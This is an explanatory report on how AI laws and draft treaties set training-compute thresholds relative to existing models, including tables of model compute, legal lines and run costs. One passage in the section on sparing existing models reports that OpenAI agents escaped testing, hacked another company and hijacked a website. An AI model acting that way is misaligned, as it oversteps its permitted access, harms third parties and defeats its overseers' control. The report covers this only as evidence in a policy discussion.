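# How AI treaties and laws set training-compute limits by reference to existing models

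## Training compute and the models used as reference points

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, legislators have written compute thresholds (or compute lines) into laws to define which models a rule covers, and researchers and campaigners have done the same in draft treaties. A developer that exceeds a threshold must, depending on the rule, report to an authority, obtain a licence, accept monitoring or stop.

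Proposed limits on training compute run from 10^21 to 10^27 operations, a millionfold range. Drafters mostly set them by reference to existing models, for example by placing the limit above or below the estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. These reference points become outdated quickly because training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. Within two years, several models can exceed a limit that was above every model when it was written.

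### What the number counts

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them as the model works through data. The adjusting comes down to additions and multiplications on numbers in floating-point format, the computer's way of storing decimals. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 2.3 × 10^21 of them and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10^25, nearly 10,000 times as many, by the figures in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*

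FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips, while training compute is a total number of FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Specialists also confuse the two quantities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as operations per second but lists values that make sense only as totals.

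A legal limit in FLOP applies to a training run, while one in FLOP/s applies to hardware, however its owner uses it. Two of the four treaty proposals covered in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) ban training above 10^27 FLOP and also cap hardware speed, one at 10^19 FLOP/s and the other at 10^20 FLOP/s. Hardware at the lower cap would need a little over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so under that proposal the speed cap would restrict training long before the FLOP limit did. At 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take about four months.

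Drafters also express computing speed in H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia H100 chip. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) forbids more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities (full text in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By contrast, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. At that rate, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

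Training also comes in stages, and drafters disagree about which ones to count. Pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on a huge general dataset, uses most of the FLOP. Post-training then improves the model with narrower methods, such as fine-tuning on examples of a task, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler say fine-tuning usually uses around 1% of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Yet post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

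They nevertheless recommend counting only pre-training, because the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training and the later stages add few FLOP. Many firms also fine-tune the same base model, so someone would have to recalculate the total for each version. A recital of the EU AI Act instead counts the compute for everything done to improve a model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft separately bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

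The 1% figure may already be out of date. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3. The usual estimates of training compute are about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1. These estimates are too rounded to calculate a share from, but the gap between them looks much larger than 1%.

### Why drafters measure compute and not capability

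A regulator who wants to act before a dangerous model exists needs a measure that is available before training. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities only after it is trained, but a developer can calculate training compute in advance from the planned design and the amount of data. A developer booking tens of thousands of chips will already have done this for its budget. Heim and Koessler add that the companies renting out the chips can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or methods. Training compute also rises with cost, so a high enough limit does not affect universities and small firms.

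Training compute is a poor measure of danger. More compute lowers a model's error rate, a lower error rate tends to go with more capability, and more capability tends to go with more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Capability can rise suddenly as the error rate falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms further weaken the relationship between compute and risk over time.

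Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. Crossing it should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They also hold that, other things equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds. The MIRI draft does the reverse and sets an outright ban at 10^24 FLOP, which many existing models exceed. Much of the disagreement over numbers comes from this difference in what a threshold triggers. Including some harmless models is acceptable if they only face further testing, but a ban has to be justified for every model it covers.

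### What crossing a line triggers

Reporting is the lightest duty. Under US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, companies had to tell the government about plans to train models using more than 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the models' weights (their trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required reporting of large computing clusters.

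Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can rebut by showing that its model poses none.

Under licensing, a developer may not start a training run without permission. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both propose requiring licences above 10^25 FLOP and banning runs above 10^27. Monitoring uses inspectors or instruments to observe the run itself. In the MIRI draft, authorities must approve and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. These proposals divide training runs into tiers by compute, each with its own rule.

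### The models

The table lists models that drafters have used as reference points, or that show where the frontier stood. "Frontier" here means the models with the most training compute at a given date. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, which labels its estimates high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The estimates it infers from benchmark scores are off by a factor of about two on average.

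| Model | Developer and year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Standing of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, 2019 | 2.3 × 10^21 | Figure given by Construction Physics |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | Base model of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24), an anchor for the MIRI draft |
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI, 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | Anchor for the MIRI draft |
| Inflection-2 | Inflection, 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Stated by the developer |
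| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low-precision, from hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High-precision, from model and dataset size |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google, 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low-precision, from benchmarks and hardware |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision |
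| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known run |

Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok 4 followed that summer, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed its training run as the largest known.

No comparable public estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none of them, not even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which lead Epoch's capability rankings. Developers mostly treat training compute as proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. A forum post, *Model size scaling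 in 2023-2031*, guesses that a current Anthropic model, "probably Mythos 5", used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If this one writer's inference is right, a developer has already crossed the highest threshold in any of these treaties.

The largest training run does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A drafter who bases a limit on the largest known run is therefore using a mid-2025 model that was not clearly ahead of its competitors even when it was released.

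### The lines

The last column of the next table divides each compute limit by the estimated compute of the largest training run known when the drafters wrote it, using the estimates above. Those estimates were made in hindsight, and the drafters may have had rougher ones. The treaty values come from Koopmanschap and Barten's compilation, which includes a fourth proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

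| Instrument | Date | Line (FLOP) | Duty above the line | Line relative to largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | Report (revoked in 2025) | 5 times GPT-4 |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | 10^26 | Safety duties (vetoed) | 2 times Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 | Notify, evaluate, mitigate, secure | 1/5 of Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
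| *A Narrow Path* | April 2025 edition | 10^25 | Licence | 1/46 of Grok-3 |
| | | 10^27 | Ban | 2 times Grok-3 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | 10^25 | Licence | 1/46 of Grok-3 |
| | | 10^27 | Ban | 2 times Grok-3 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2025 | 10^25 | Ban | 1/46 of Grok-3 |
| MIRI draft treaty | November 2025 | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 1/50,000 of Grok 4 |
| | | 10^24 | Ban | 1/500 of Grok 4 |

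The legal consequences of training a model with 10^25 FLOP differ from row to row. A developer in Europe has to file a notice, while two of the treaties would require a licence and a third would make the training illegal.

Older proposals cover an even wider range. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a limit of 10^21 from Miotti and Akash Wasil, which is less than half the compute used to train GPT-2. It also lists 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI, whose proposal also counts a model's parameters. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that the US AI Diffusion Framework reused the figure of 10^26.

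### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler classified possible thresholds by their position relative to the frontier, which in July 2024 lay between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They thought a threshold above the frontier, at 10^26 to 10^27, would cover the models that matter most, because those may have dangerous abilities that are new and hard to predict. It would also let the regulator focus on a few developers, but it may miss risky models that already exist. They placed the Executive Order's threshold in this category.

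Setting a compute threshold at the level of the largest current models makes sense if those models already show warning signs. Some companies had reported that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, but a government may want to check this itself and ensure that every developer at that level tests for them. Heim and Koessler interpret the EU AI Act's threshold this way, even though it was a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run at the time.

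They called a threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25 in 2024, a "very cautious approach". It leaves a wide margin of safety in case testers have missed abilities in existing models, but it is also the most likely to burden companies, and the regulators who must check their reports, over models that turn out to be harmless. They allowed that it could become the right choice if society adapts too slowly to rising capabilities.

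They argue that in all three positions the drafter should judge models by their capabilities after post-training, since people will use the post-trained versions. A regulator could also lower the compute limit by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements in post-training.

Heim and Koessler's bands are now out of date because the largest models use more compute. Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 is no longer above the frontier, and the equivalent of their lowest band would now run from 10^25 to 10^26. The threshold for the MIRI ban is ten times lower than the bottom of that range, which makes it lower relative to the largest models than any threshold Heim and Koessler compared.

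### What a run costs at each line

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model at the European and American thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their rated speed. Each chip then delivers 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes 3.47 million chip-hours, or $6.9 million. He multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. The estimate depends heavily on the hardware. Before the allowance for failures, 10^26 FLOP would cost $119 million on older A100 chips and $69 million on H100s.

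Those prices are out of date. *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, by Heffernan, cites Epoch AI data showing that the performance buyers of AI chips get for the same money has grown by roughly 49% a year since 2023. Over the two and a half years since Clark wrote, that compounds to about 2.7 times the performance. The right-hand column below applies this factor to his figures, and the rows he did not calculate are scaled in proportion.

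| Line (FLOP) | Cost on Clark's 2024 assumptions | Rough cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1 million | $0.4 million |
| 10^25 | $10.4 million | $4 million |
| 10^26 | $104 million | $40 million |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | $400 million |

The costs in the 2026 column are extrapolated rather than taken from market quotes. They assume that rental prices have followed chip performance per dollar, which may not be true if there has been a shortage. They also exclude salaries and the experiments before a large run. By the same calculation, a run at the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $4,000.

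## Setting the line just above existing models

In late 2023, American officials set their first training-compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, more than any publicly known training run had used. Every model already on sale fell below the threshold, and the next generation would probably exceed it.

The argument for setting the line just above existing models is that people know more about models already in use. Users run into a released model's failures, and outside researchers have months to attack it and publish what they find. A model trained with five times as much compute has no such record of use and testing, so a regulator with a small staff learns most by examining those larger models first. The line also affects only a few developers, as Heim and Koessler noted.

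A limit set just above existing models is also easier to negotiate, because a company will fight a rule that takes a product off the market much harder than one that delays its next product. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down, and investors began to ask what a pause would cost. According to analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), current models could keep serving customers while training stopped. One of them, Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected no "material slowdown" in growth.

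Anthropic has since done a small version of this itself. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model from November until at least January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, which applies only to the next large run while smaller experiments continue. Amodei also wants federal law to require companies to assess the risks before each new training run.

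### GPT-4 as the ceiling

The first well-known proposal of this kind named a model and gave no compute figure. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training "systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, as quoted in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

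That ceiling was easy to picture, since anyone could pay to use GPT-4, but it would have been harder to enforce. The signatories did not define what made one system more powerful than another, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it had used to train GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a debate on the subject later that year, described the limit in terms of compute. There was at least some agreement among participants that a successful pause would mean governments banning models with more training compute than GPT-4, while smaller ones would be allowed or would have to go through a licensing agency. They disagreed about what "pause" meant and whether one would help.

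A ceiling set exactly at GPT-4 also leaves no margin, so a competitor planning a model of about the same size could not have known whether it was allowed to start training.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, about 4.8 times the later estimate for GPT-4, with a lower threshold for biological models. The day after he signed it, Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* gave a rumoured figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so outsiders could already see that the main threshold was several times higher. The article called the number arbitrary and expected it to have little short-term effect. No released model seemed to exceed it, and the firms most likely to do so had promised the White House in July that they would test their models before release.

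People who had drafted training-compute limits admitted that the limits were an imperfect starting point for distinguishing the best current systems from the next generation, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press story. The 10^26 FLOP threshold was also meant to be temporary, until the Commerce Department wrote standards to replace it. Understanding AI gave a good reason to replace it, which is that better algorithms may let a developer beat GPT-4 with far less computation.

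The order's hardware threshold matched its training threshold fairly well. Companies had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s and fast internal connections. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at the 40% of rated speed that Clark assumed. To cross the training threshold unnoticed, a developer would have needed to train on slower hardware for much longer.

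President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. xAI released Grok-3 the following month, so while the order was in force, no developer released a model that outsiders believe crossed its line. The order may still have affected xAI, because developers had to report once they planned to train such a model, and xAI must have done much of Grok-3's training before the revocation.

### Senator Wiener's argument for SB 1047

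California state senator Scott Wiener used the federal number in SB 1047, a bill he introduced in February 2024. He called the line "a clear way to exclude" the many models that, on current evidence, cannot cause critical harm. He wrote that testers had already examined the public models for highly hazardous capabilities and that the bill would not cover them. To be covered, a model also had to cost at least $100 million to build. When KSL ran its story, no public model met both conditions, though companies had probably started work on some that would.

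Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist who opposed the threshold, asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit arm, saw "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute backed the bill, granted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but he thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

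Hooker's objection weakens Wiener's position less than it seems to. Wiener needed only the models below the line to be harmless enough to ignore, not compute to measure danger above it, and the tests gave him some reason to think the models of 2024 were that harmless. But a line at 10^26 also exempts every later model trained with less compute, however good its methods, and tests in 2024 could not cover models trained in 2026. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, made the related point that developers were already doing more with smaller models and that the number was starting to become obsolete.

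The cost condition would have moved the line over time. By Clark's estimate, the two conditions set nearly the same threshold in 2024. At rough late-2026 prices, $100 million buys 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cost condition would now determine which models the law covered, and each fall in chip prices would exempt somewhat larger models.

### SB 53, RAISE and Illinois SB 315

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but on 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

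Wiener had defended the threshold on the grounds that it was above existing models, but by then Grok 4 had used about five times as much compute. SB 53 therefore covers models that already exist, whereas in 2023 the same threshold would have covered only the next generation.

A revenue test now does much to keep the list of heavily regulated firms short. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model above the compute line. Large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. The revenue of affiliates counts, including companies under indirect control, so a parent company with high revenue cannot avoid these duties by keeping its laboratory in a separate small firm.

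Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025, a frontier model needed both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A developer counted as large once it had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). A later amendment, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It keeps the 10^26 line but drops the cost test, and it defines a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

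A compute-cost test catches any laboratory that spends heavily on training, but a revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, even if it trains the largest model in the world. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), that laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents and produce a transparency report when it deployed a model. It would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This exemption is poorly placed, because those summaries are the one duty aimed squarely at models used only internally.

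New York's transparency-report requirement also exempts existing models by date. A developer must issue a report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model already on the market needs none until its developer substantially modifies it, regardless of how much compute went into it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, where SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and has similar requirements, plus independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

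### The federal bills

Members of Congress have mostly used the same threshold. A 2025 bill would have had the Department of Energy test any system above 10^26 operations, a bar "set deliberately high" according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A June 2026 federal draft also used 10^26. Unlike the states, it applied a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers, the lower class, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

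The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with others in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It divides developers into three classes. Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report on each model it deploys and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also write a safety framework, pay for an annual audit of it and register with the Commerce Department. Very large ones must hire a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their precautions are adequate.

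| Instrument | Compute line (FLOP) | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Model cost at least $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE, 2025 version | 10^26 | Over $100 million in compute costs | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue, for heavier duties | In force |
| RAISE, final version | 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue, for heavier duties | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
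| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | In committee |

The sponsors present the money tests as a way to spare small firms. *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a joint statement saying that smaller innovators could spend their time building technology instead of on federal red tape. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focused only on "the handful of companies" at the top, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The spending test partly closes the gap in the state laws because it measures what a company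 spends on AI. But a developer must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion and earns nothing still avoids the heavier duties.

Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the compute figure at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary must also set the figure to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. These requirements could conflict. If better methods let a developer build something as capable as today's leading models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary would have a reason to lower the figure but no power to do so.

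In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi describes one critic who called the bill awful because the regulator could move its thresholds and so threaten open models. As introduced, the bill only let the regulator raise the thresholds, which would release companies from the law.

The bill does provide for the possibility that an existing model proves dangerous. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last 45 days, and final ones 90 days unless renewed. But the power applies only to frontier models, meaning those above 10^26, so it would not cover a smaller model with the same abilities.

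The bill is still in committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking it by the end of November and might go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

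### The hardwired pause

All of these laws let a company cross the line if it files the required paperwork. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how to stop companies from crossing it. They call the plan a "hardwired pause" because the chips would enforce it.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday outline a pause in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint carried in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models for users. Some of these would have the weights of one approved model built into the circuit. Governments would meanwhile register the existing training chips, check that nobody trains models on them, and phase them out. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday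 told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years if the United States and China both wanted one and could verify each other's compliance.

The three describe cheating as training at a scale "significantly beyond" current models like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They write that this would take an evader hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. They give no figure in FLOP in either the op-ed or the interview. Fithian came closest when he told Nautilus that Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At Clark's rate of 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, 100,000 chips would perform between 0.8 × 10^27 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time.

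That calculation is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Chips newer than the H100 would do more computation, and OpenAI may have used some of the chips for other work. Still, it puts Astra's training compute near 10^27, the level at which two of the treaty proposals would ban training. A clear violation would take more compute than that.

The missing number matters less here than it would in a statute, because an inspector can look for a hidden fleet of 100,000 chips without knowing the exact limit, while a prosecutor would need to know whether a training run exceeded it. The paper concedes that hiding training will become easier as training methods improve, and it says the possible length of the pause depends on how quickly that happens.

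Building the weights into the chip has a drawback that the op-ed does not discuss. If testers later find a dangerous ability in such a model, its developer cannot retrain it, and someone has to remove the chips. This makes the initial approval of a model very important. Holliday suggested that the chips could run only models that had passed some safety standard, which is a stricter condition than being on the market when the pause began.

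AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could impose a cruder freeze, without new chips or a numerical compute limit, by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for customers. The group regards this as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume.

### Problems with sparing what exists

This approach assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave alone, but two incidents in 2026 cast doubt on that. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and in the other they hijacked a public website. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites both as signs that current systems can break out of their safety confines. The agents that hacked the company had escaped from testing, so that case is better evidence about developers' newest systems than about models the public had used for a year,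 though a compute limit does not distinguish between them.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out when pausing at the current capability level helps. It separates the hazard of moving to a more capable model from the hazard of having a model of a given level in the world, which accumulates at a rate of w per month. A pause of δ months adds δ × w to the total hazard and removes none if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause and compute does not grow.

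When compute is growing, the effect of a pause depends on when it starts. In the paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds only 0.0282 of hazard while everyone waits, because the first model is not very dangerous, and it saves 0.201 afterwards. If the pause begins 12.8 months in, the added and saved hazard are equal, and any later pause raises the risk. The calculation assumes that the hazard of each step up is proportional to the speed of development. If fast catching-up is disproportionately dangerous, even the early pause might do harm. On this reasoning, a limit that spares existing models is more likely to reduce risk if it is set while those models are weak.

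A limit set some way above existing models also permits new models that nobody has used yet. The executive order left a gap above GPT-4, and the estimated training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.5 falls within it. None of these models had the record of use that justified leaving GPT-4 alone. Under a reporting requirement, such models simply go unreported, but a ban at the same level would allow developers to build the first models beyond anyone's experience.

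When the limit is set just above existing models, companies and countries without a leading model lose the chance to build one. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the developers of the leading models could become "privileged monopolists" during a pause unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules for that reason.

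Where a treaty sets the line also determines how much warning the parties get if one of them cheats. The forum post *AI breakout time* takes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. That deal limited enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. A pause that lets both sides keep their best models leaves a cheater with less progress to make than a pause that sets the line lower.

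The warning time also shrinks while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause in 2035, with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated late would need less time to reach the frozen frontier than one that cheated early. The agreement holds only while the other side still has time to respond. Ending the production of training chips, as the hardwired pause would, slows that process, but it is a much bigger concession than leaving existing models alone. Chipmakers' shareholders seem to have recognized this, as Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% on the first trading day after Amodei's essay in September.

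## Setting the line below the leading models

A training-compute threshold set below the leading models covers models that people already use. The European Union set one in 2024 to make the companies behind those models test and report on them. Researchers at MIRI have since proposed a much lower threshold. Nobody could train a new model above it, but existing ones could stay in use.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25

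The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Training compute is only a way of recognising such models. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

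A model meets this definition if it is as good as the best models, whether or not it poses a particular danger. Legislators could therefore cover the leading models of 2024 without first proving that any of them was harmful.

The recitals of the EU AI Act, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities at the time. They call the threshold an initial one, which the Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with benchmarks. They add that a company can foresee how much compute its training will use. The Commission gave a blunter reason in the questions and answers it published after negotiators settled the Act in December 2023. It wrote that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above 10^25 FLOP well enough and that these models might pose systemic risks, so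 it was reasonable to ask more of the companies that made them.

The number suits that purpose because the leading models were already above it. A line at half of GPT-4's estimated compute also allows for some error in the estimate. Inflection-2's training compute was almost exactly at the line.

GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed that threshold, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft agreement. They cannot all match the most advanced models, so the presumption now covers many that the definition, read strictly, would leave out.

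Article 52 lets a company try to rebut the presumption. It must still notify the Commission, but it may include arguments that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the duties apply. The arguments must concern the specific model, so a general complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk would not help.

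GPT-4 was among the best models in the world in 2023 but is far behind GPT-6 Astra now. The definition suggests that a company that trained a model of GPT-4's ability today could make a good case that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The case would be weaker for a popular product, because the Act's definition of systemic risk also takes account of a model's reach in the European market.

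The Commission can still designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. This power is suited to models like DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP but competed with much larger models.

The duties began on 2 August 2025. The Act also covers models already on the market by then, but their developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and some of those models may leave the market first. The Commission kept the 10^25 figure in its July 2025 guidelines for developers. It can change the figure by a delegated act, without full approval from the European Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

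A low line here mostly adds paperwork and testing for companies, and does not stop any of them from training a model. At rough late-2026 prices, 10^25 FLOP costs about $4 million, so the line now affects much smaller companies than legislators had in mind.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like other drafters, they would rather limit capabilities but cannot test a model before it exists, so they limit training compute at three levels.

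| Line (FLOP) | Rule above the line | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips | Rough cost in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | 1 week | $4,000 |
| 10^23 | Ban on post-training | 10 weeks | $40,000 |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training | 2 years | $400,000 |

The times assume that the sixteen chips, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, run at half their rated speed.

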